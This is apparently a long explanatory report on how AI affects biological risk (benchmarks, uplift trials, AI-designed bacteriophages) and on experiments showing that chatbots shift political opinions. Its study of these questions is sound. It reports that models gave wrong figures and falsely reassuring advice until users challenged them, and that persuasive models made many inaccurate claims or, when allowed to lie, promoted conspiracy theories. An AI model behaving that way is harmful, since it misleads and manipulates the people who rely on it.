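Developers now use harmless design problems to track the same ability. For one of Anthropic's tests, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished measurements of RNA sequences without saying what they measured. The model had to predict the scores of more sequences, then design new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people since 2018, most of them strong candidates for jobs that combine biology with machine learning. Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th percentile of these people on prediction and the 75th percentile on design. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best person's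 result.

In a second test, Mythos 5.1 had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a virus's protein shell would assemble correctly. The virus is harmless, and gene therapies use it to deliver DNA. Using only its general knowledge, Mythos 5.1 made better predictions than a standard specialised protein model. Anthropic calls both tests necessary but insufficient signs of an ability to design new biological sequences. The results are good evidence of skill at small, well-defined problems with a numerical answer.

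Planning a whole project is less well defined, so Anthropic asked specialists to work through scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Nobody thought it comparable to a world-leading expert. With so few raters, the disagreement among the chemists is as important as any average.

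The experts judged the plans they had developed with the model largely feasible. When Anthropic's science fellows did a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The model's answers were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or included figures that turned out to be guesses, and they were reassuring about obstacles until users challenged them. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that people who need a model's help may not know when its advice is bad.

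Non-specialists appeared more capable in a defensive exercise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But Anthropic had no teams attempt it without AI, so it is unclear how much the model contributed to the results. Every participant had a doctorate or experience with language models, and no team had to carry out its plan.

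Specialised biological design tools usually require expertise to operate. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues consider whether a general-purpose AI agent could reduce the expertise needed by choosing and running the tools for the user. If agents become reliable at this, testing chatbots and design tools separately will understate what a person can do with both together.

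### Viruses that an AI model designed

Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, taught an AI model to recognise patterns in natural DNA and then had it write new genomes (Zimmer, New York Times, 2026). Semafor's *Scientists unveil new AI-made viruses* (2026) compares the training to the way ChatGPT learns from words. The team built the designs in the laboratory and obtained working *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect only bacteria and are harmless to people.

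BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that the work produced 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious to bacteria than their natural templates. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* notes that the viruses are more than 90 per cent similar to known ones, although Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that some may differ enough to count as new species. The model was therefore producing variations on a known kind of virus, but this is still a considerable advance on designing a single protein, because the parts of a genome have to work together.

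As precautions, the scientists trained the model without data on viruses that infect plants or animals, and they chose to make viruses that attack only one species of bacterium. Scientific American points out that these measures were largely voluntary. Anyone can download the model, and people have already adapted it to other tasks.

The scientists first described the viruses in a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published the study on 6 August 2026. The formal publication renewed attention to the viruses, and commentators discussed them as "new" in September 2026, although they were about a year old and there had been no second breakthrough.

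### From a computed candidate to a working agent

A design on a computer is a prediction about what will happen in the physical world, and most such predictions fail. Roughly one in 20 of the bacteriophage team's about 300 designs worked. The team were expert scientists with a well-equipped laboratory, working on one of the simplest and best-understood kinds of virus.

A long list of candidate molecules can be mostly false alarms, even when the software that produced it is fairly accurate. Suppose a company searches 10,000 molecules for a medicine and 100 of them would work. Its software correctly flags 90 per cent of those 100, but also flags 10 per cent of the rest. The resulting list has 90 good molecules and 990 bad ones, so only one in 12 would work. Somebody still has to make and test them to find out which. None of the 40,000 molecules from the 2022 study were made or tested as part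 of it.

Some designs are also much easier to test than others. A scientist can see within days whether a bacteriophage kills bacteria in a dish, and can easily try again if it doesn't. No laboratory test can settle how a disease would behave in a human population, because that depends on people's immunity and behaviour as well as on the genome. Neither benchmarks nor demonstrations with bacteriophages cover production at scale, storage or delivery, which state weapons programmes struggled with for years.

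Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares benchmark scores to memorising a driver's manual, which does not necessarily predict how someone will drive. The comparison fits Active Site's own trial, where chatbots did not significantly help novices. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tests of dangerous abilities should measure how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, whereas most benchmarks measure only whether it can do a task. Brent and McKelvey, who are much more worried about current models, also want better benchmarks, based on the elements that make a technical project succeed.

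Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It says short automated tests may miss the nuances of using a model in a real research environment. But it adds that they may also miss the risk from general improvements that make all biological research more productive. The first problem would make benchmarks overstate the danger, and the second would make them understate it.

### Warnings or medical progress

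In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that governments and companies should build several layers of defence now, before AI-enabled weapons are undeniably within reach or somebody has used one. Guerra writes that AI models can now design new viruses as well as nature does, or better. That is fair for the few designs that infected bacteria more effectively than their templates, but 19 in 20 designs failed to produce a working virus.

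*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70 per cent said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The specialists worried most about a pandemic agent, ahead of chemical attacks. The survey measures how widespread concern is, and most respondents had probably seen the same few demonstrations as everyone else.

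Those who see mainly a medical advance can point to nearer-term uses. New bacteriophages could attack bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill, and new viral shells could deliver gene therapies more safely. Doctors already use engineered viruses to carry genes into patients' cells. Zimmer notes that researchers learned long ago to build viral genomes from scratch and use them to study vaccines and antiviral drugs. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider present precautions adequate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cautions that the gravest warnings rest on limited evidence.

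Few people dispute that the research is dual-use, but there is disagreement about how far success with bacteriophages carries over to viruses that infect people. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who studies biosecurity, told Scientific American that scientists should not extend the work to viruses that infect more complex organisms without safeguards, and are not yet ready to do so.

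Leaving a few families of virus out of a model's training data is an effective precaution if the model can design a dangerous virus only after training on closely related ones, but achieves much less if it can work out the design from viral genomes in general. Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Scientific American that researchers do not know which is true. Nor do they know whether a model with the beginnings of this ability would take six months, a year or longer to develop it fully.

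## Trials of whether AI helps people do biological work

A benchmark tests what a model can do when an expert has already written the question. Someone doing laboratory work has to think of the question, judge the answer and act on it, and can fail at any of these steps. To measure how much AI helps such a person, researchers run *uplift trials*, which compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

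### What makes the comparison fair

Random assignment spreads talent and patience evenly between the groups on average. If volunteers could choose whether to use AI, the most technically able might choose it, and their success would prove little about the AI. Small groups can still be uneven by chance, and in a group of five, one gifted person accounts for a fifth of the result.

Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so researchers have to block those answers to keep the control group from using AI. A trial with this kind of control group measures how much AI helps in total, but not how much a new model helps someone who already has last year's.

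Researchers also choose one main measure, the *primary outcome*, before the trial starts, so that nobody can pick the most striking one afterwards. A long trial produces dozens of measurements, and even if AI made no difference, 20 independent comparisons would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent level.

The trials use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous work. How closely the tasks resemble that work is a matter of judgement, and a person who succeeds at them may still be unable to make a weapon.

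### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group, using numbers from a public source so that outsiders could check the assignment. The laboratory held 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

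Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. The researchers taught participants laboratory safety and told them what result each task required, but did not teach them techniques or tell them how to get the result. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All 153 participants had four hours of training in how to use chatbots before they were randomly assigned to groups.

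Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed the groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, citing limits on the materials they had supplied, but they still did not know who had been in which group.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers counted them as not finishing, which preserved the balance that random assignment created.

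### Four people against five

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8 per cent and AI would have looked slightly helpful.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6 per cent, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of between under 2 and about 17 per cent. The primary result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

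The trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped, because the tasks were far harder for novices than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. The researchers had assumed that about 19 per cent of people would finish with the internet and 40 per cent with AI. About 75 people in each group would then have given the trial a *statistical power* of 90 per cent, meaning a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size if it was real. Because so few people finished, the researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

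### Signs of a modest benefit

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for some tasks being harder and some people more able. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as for the primary outcome by coincidence.) If 20 in 100 novices would complete such a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all.

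The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were separate tests, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few people who start well can therefore keep their group ahead for the rest of the task. An analysis that treats each person's progress as a single result puts the probability that AI users tended to get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

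The clearest gain was in keeping a cell culture alive. In the AI group 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent in the internet group, and AI users succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). With four tasks compared, at least one would show a result as strong as P = 0.025 by chance about one time in ten.

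The researchers conclude that AI helped novices modestly but did not substantially increase the number who finished. That is a fair reading, but the evidence for a benefit is weaker than evidence from a primary outcome would be, because they decided on the pooled analysis only after the trial. The evidence against a very large benefit is stronger, since both intervals have an upper limit of about 2.6.

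### Smaller and unpublished laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, with ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. The task was a routine piece of genetic engineering with harmless bacteria, and took about three days. Three of the five with AI completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

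If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about one time in four. The figures for the second attempt also contain an error. The paper reports that one more person in the control group succeeded, which would bring the total to two, but it gives the total as three. The total for the AI group is four. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the study cannot show how far people would have got by themselves.

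The paper's observations of people at work are more useful than its totals. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The later model avoided this mistake but gave such long answers that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal significance tests suit this kind of study. They would prefer to record in detail where people get stuck and to split tasks into segments, so that someone who fails the first part can still attempt the second. The summary on Los Alamos National Laboratory's website goes further than the paper, stating that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills.

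Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, give more support to the view that AI helps. The institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is partly consistent with Active Site's results, since some of its novices also succeeded, both with AI and without it. The institute had not released most of its laboratory results when it announced the finding in December 2025. Without a control group's success rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the success came from AI.

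### Novices at a desk

Studies of work done at a computer have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Zhang and colleagues label that interval as one for an *odds ratio*. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 20 per cent chance of success is odds of one to four. Multiplying the odds by four multiplies the success rate by somewhat less than four. They also report adjusted accuracy, which rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5 to just over 17 per cent.

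The gains varied a good deal from test to test:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with the same help. The study had 57 participants, but only ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 usually did one programming task each. Some participants had experience in testing language models, which most novices lack.

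The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for writing laboratory instructions. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for work with viruses, compared with those using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's article reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is close only when success is rare. If 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 in 100 with AI, or 2.7 times as many. The institute tested selected AI-written instructions in a laboratory to check its grading, but the 4.7 figure doesn't measure whether people could carry out the instructions they wrote.

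### Why desk and laboratory results differ

Zhang's novices and Active Site's used several of the same models, so better technology does not explain the gap between the two results. Chance is also unlikely to explain all of it. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing Active Site's core tasks by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 23 per cent, which is above the interval around the actual result, whose upper end is about 17 per cent.

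A model can do the whole of a written task, and models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model got 49 per cent by itself, while novices with AI got 25 per cent. Many novices would have done better by copying the model's answer than by second-guessing it. In a laboratory, novices still have to carry out the work themselves, which takes manual skill that a good answer doesn't give them.

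Test questions also give the model the relevant details in the right technical terms, whereas a novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. In Active Site's trial, four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret them. But people who uploaded more pictures or used the chatbots more heavily did no better at keeping cells alive.

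The long virology task in the table suggests another explanation. It was the only test where AI gave no advantage, and the only one for which Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper. They suspect that this removed the need to find information, the part of the job where AI helps most. The result is less certain than the others because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. If they are right, AI should help less wherever people have another good source of information. Active Site's participants had YouTube, which both groups rated as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what a technique should look like. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped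 them.

The trial does not fit neatly with sceptics' long-standing argument that the main obstacle is skills people cannot write down. Those skills probably explain part of the gap, but more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which depends heavily on manual skill and observation. That was many more than the researchers expected, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI users had more trouble with a task that involved choosing the right materials and working with genetic sequences, because the models often got these wrong. They ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

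So beginners were held back partly by advice they could not recognise as bad. Better models could reduce that problem without teaching anyone manual skill.

### Experts who plan on paper

Both controlled studies in Peppin and colleagues' 2024 review found no significant benefit from chatbots, but they involved only desk work. RAND had small teams plan imaginary attacks with public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, half of whom had GPT-4. The models in both studies are now long out of date. Experts may gain more than beginners, since in OpenAI's study AI raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by only 0.25.

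Developers have since made such trials part of their safety testing, and the results can affect how they release a model. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic's later trials mostly involve people with doctorates.

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of virology that was already in the scientific literature. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Everyone had 16 hours. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would make it fail.

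People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet group. But the best procedure had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

Someone who tries out a procedure can find and correct its mistakes, and correcting four critical failures takes less work than correcting seven. Without corrections, both procedures would fail if one critical failure is enough. This trial ended with the written document, so it could not measure whether the participants would have managed to make those corrections. Anthropic adds that the work would be hard even for experts with a perfect procedure.

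Comparisons between models are unreliable with groups this small. In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people with its successor, Opus 4.6. A difference of one failure could come from the schedule, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, or from one group being more skilled. Mythos Preview also wrote five procedures alone, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures, so there is little sign that the biologists improved on the model's own work.

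In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan an imaginary catastrophe. The graders found no plan that both drew heavily on the model's help and was likely to work. In several cases, the model elaborated on an unworkable idea without questioning it.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, with teams that were more like a real group. Each of the five teams had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reported uplift measures how helpful people thought the model was, which can differ from how much it improved their work. In a separate exercise, seven chemists had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic describes the benefit as significant, but one unusually strong or weak chemist can shift the average of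 a three-person control group a lot.

The company also ran an earlier version of its crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5, in which three teams included plant-disease specialists and three did not. Two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. The change probably has more to do with who took part than with the model. Graders of the June exercise estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. But here too no team worked without AI, so the exercise did not measure how much time it saved.

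The baseline also affects what these results mean. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's uplift against the tools people had in 2023, so a new model can show large uplift by this measure even if a competitor's existing chatbot would have helped just as much.

### Ageing models and the missing expert trial

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, described its practical difficulties in an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took up most of four people's time for over a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running, including GPT-5, which participants could use only for about the last quarter of the sessions. The results appeared six months after the trial ended.

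The figures therefore describe models more than a year old, and people who may have been less used to chatbots than today's novices. Both are reasons to expect more uplift now. Nobody can use benchmark scores to calculate how much more, because the same scores had led most forecasters to expect a large effect in 2025.

A larger trial would give a clearer answer. By a standard calculation, it would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Giving people more time would also help, because more of them would finish. Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial well. He estimates that one leading biology benchmark cost $2.9 million, and once a trial has its participants, adding another model is fairly simple.

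There seems to be no published randomised trial of whether AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. The published laboratory trials recruited beginners, and the experts in developers' trials did written tasks. The worry that trained people will benefit first has therefore not been tested in the laboratory, where it matters most. Righetti explains that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is difficult to define when the work is new. If experts can already do a task, AI has little room to improve their success rate, but a task at the limit of their ability could produce dangerous knowledge. He wants researchers to start piloting trial designs now.

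Developers run most of the expert trials on their own products. They can remove a model's safeguards and test it before release, which outsiders can do only with their cooperation. But they also choose the tasks, set the level that counts as worrying and decide what to publish. Active Site is independent of the developers, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund its trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design.

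In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it may leave out uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. The human tests it reported for Mythos 5.1 had no group working without AI. An outside review by MCNAIR urged the company to expand its human tests and commission independent risk assessments.

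Companies usually release a model within days or weeks of finishing it, which leaves too little time for an eight-week trial. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using them to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer could tighten the safeguards. This would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

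## Experiments on AI and political persuasion

Persuasion experiments can fit into a short online survey, so researchers can recruit thousands of people. The results are also clearer than those of the biology trials. Current AI models change people's political opinions in conversation, usually by more than campaign advertising does.

### Measuring a change of mind

Participants first rate how far they agree with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to chat with a model told to argue for one side. The others form a control group, which may chat with a model about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

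The control group matters because people often give a slightly different answer the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuaded group ends at 58 while the control group ends at 48. The effect of the conversation is then 10 percentage points, not 13. Researchers can also use the first rating to adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise.

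Moving 10 points on this scale changes a voter's side only if it takes them past the middle, as a move from 45 to 55 does. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 is still opposed. An effect of 10 points therefore doesn't mean that 10 voters in 100 changed sides, so some researchers also report how many people support a policy when they have to choose between yes and no.

### Two large studies from 2025

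For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had more than 42,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. They report that the average version they tested moved opinions by 9.4 points in conversations of about nine minutes. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

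Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Training after the initial stage mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size that OpenAI had trained differently after that stage were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 to 9 points by selecting its more persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign with modest resources could therefore use a persuasive model even if the largest companies had safeguards on theirs.

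In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots raised support for their candidate by two to three points out of 100, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later.

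The chatbots had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of adverts tested in the previous two presidential elections. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The shift was 10 to 14 points in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters' opinions about a very familiar candidate seem harder to change than their opinions about a question they have rarely considered.

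Newer models give similar results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and Tappin's team compared eight ways of arguing, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested. Lin and colleagues also found that factual information was among the best predictors of success.

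Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but the more persuasive versions tended to make more errors. Only 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to concentrate on supplying information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A person talking to the more persuasive system would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

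The errors do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its inaccurate claims became slightly more common, but it was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The errors more likely occur because a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of well-established ones. In Lin's experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more errors than the others, even though all the chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts.

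Lying helps persuasion more when the position being argued is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy found the model more informative than those who heard the case against it. But telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the effect on people's beliefs. Most policy disputes have plenty of true evidence on both sides, so lying adds little, but someone promoting a false conspiracy theory has much less true evidence to use.

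### AI against debaters and canvassers

Beating an advertisement is a fairly low standard, since an advertisement cannot answer a voter's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared AI models with human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

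The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public and roughly the top tenth of 1,154 competitors in a persuasion tournament. They also included 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | Lead of AI over them, in points |
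|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

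The AI's advantage in text came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment may therefore overstate the AI's advantage in settings where it cannot say more than a person. The debaters also could not paste in prepared answers, as a real campaigner might, and nobody in the study was talking to a friend or doctor they already trusted.

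A fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but the amount was small, and participants decided straight after the conversation.

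What changes people's opinions may not change their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found sizeable effects on actions such as signing petitions. But the effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and the fact-heavy conversations that worked best on attitudes were less effective at getting people to act.

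The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among respondents who had discussed political issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A conversation shortly before polling day would therefore matter more than one the previous winter. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

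### When persuasion becomes manipulation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. He notes that people often confuse the two. Experiments that measure only changes of opinion cannot tell them apart, because sound and false arguments can produce the same shift.

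The distinction depends partly on whether people can examine the reasons in practice. Participants in the 2026 experiments received dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour and seemed largely unable to tell which were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) between the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation and how strongly the participant felt that the persuader had made things up. A campaigner could therefore mislead people without planning to, by using a model that makes many claims and not checking them.

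A chatbot can also mislead people about why it is talking to them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tests whether disclosure changes how far a chatbot moves people's opinions. A plain label had little effect. Telling people before the chat that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, reduced its influence on all 60 issues, by an estimated two points or more on each. The researchers had chosen issues on which AI had been especially persuasive, so the reduction may be smaller on other issues.

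A general warning can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies with 3,208 people. Some learned beforehand that a model can be instructed to persuade and may therefore give biased or selective information, and they were less susceptible to the model's arguments.

Some of the effect in other experiments may therefore depend on people treating the chatbot as a neutral source. This cannot explain all of it, because opinions in Lin's study shifted even though participants knew, according to Nature Asia, that the AI would try to persuade them.

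### Tailoring the message to the person

Fears about AI and elections often involve *microtargeting*, adapting a message to the individual or group receiving it. In theory, this works because people care about different things, so a message about schools might win over a parent but not a pensioner. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, note that microtargeting has worked in a variety of settings and that most scholars accept its power.

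Critics doubt that groups differ enough in their responses to the same message to make tailoring worthwhile. The largest test, a 2025 study by Hackenburg and Tappin's team, supports them. The team tried several methods of personalisation, from telling the model what the person thought and why to training it on people's age, politics and other details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), roughly 5 per cent of the average effect of 9.4 points, and no method added more than one point. Supplying facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation.

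*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. This agrees with Hackenburg's study on tailoring but not on interaction, since Hackenburg's participants changed their minds considerably more after a conversation than after reading a message. Hackenburg's finding on interaction is more reliable because the study was much larger.

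Tailoring may add little to a conversation because the person reveals their concerns as they talk, and the model can respond to those without a profile. This would not apply to a one-way message, where a profile is the only source of such information. The experiments also varied what the model said, not whom it contacted. A campaign might still gain a lot by using personal data to find undecided voters in marginal districts, even if it sent them all the same argument.

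### Eight weeks of covert argument

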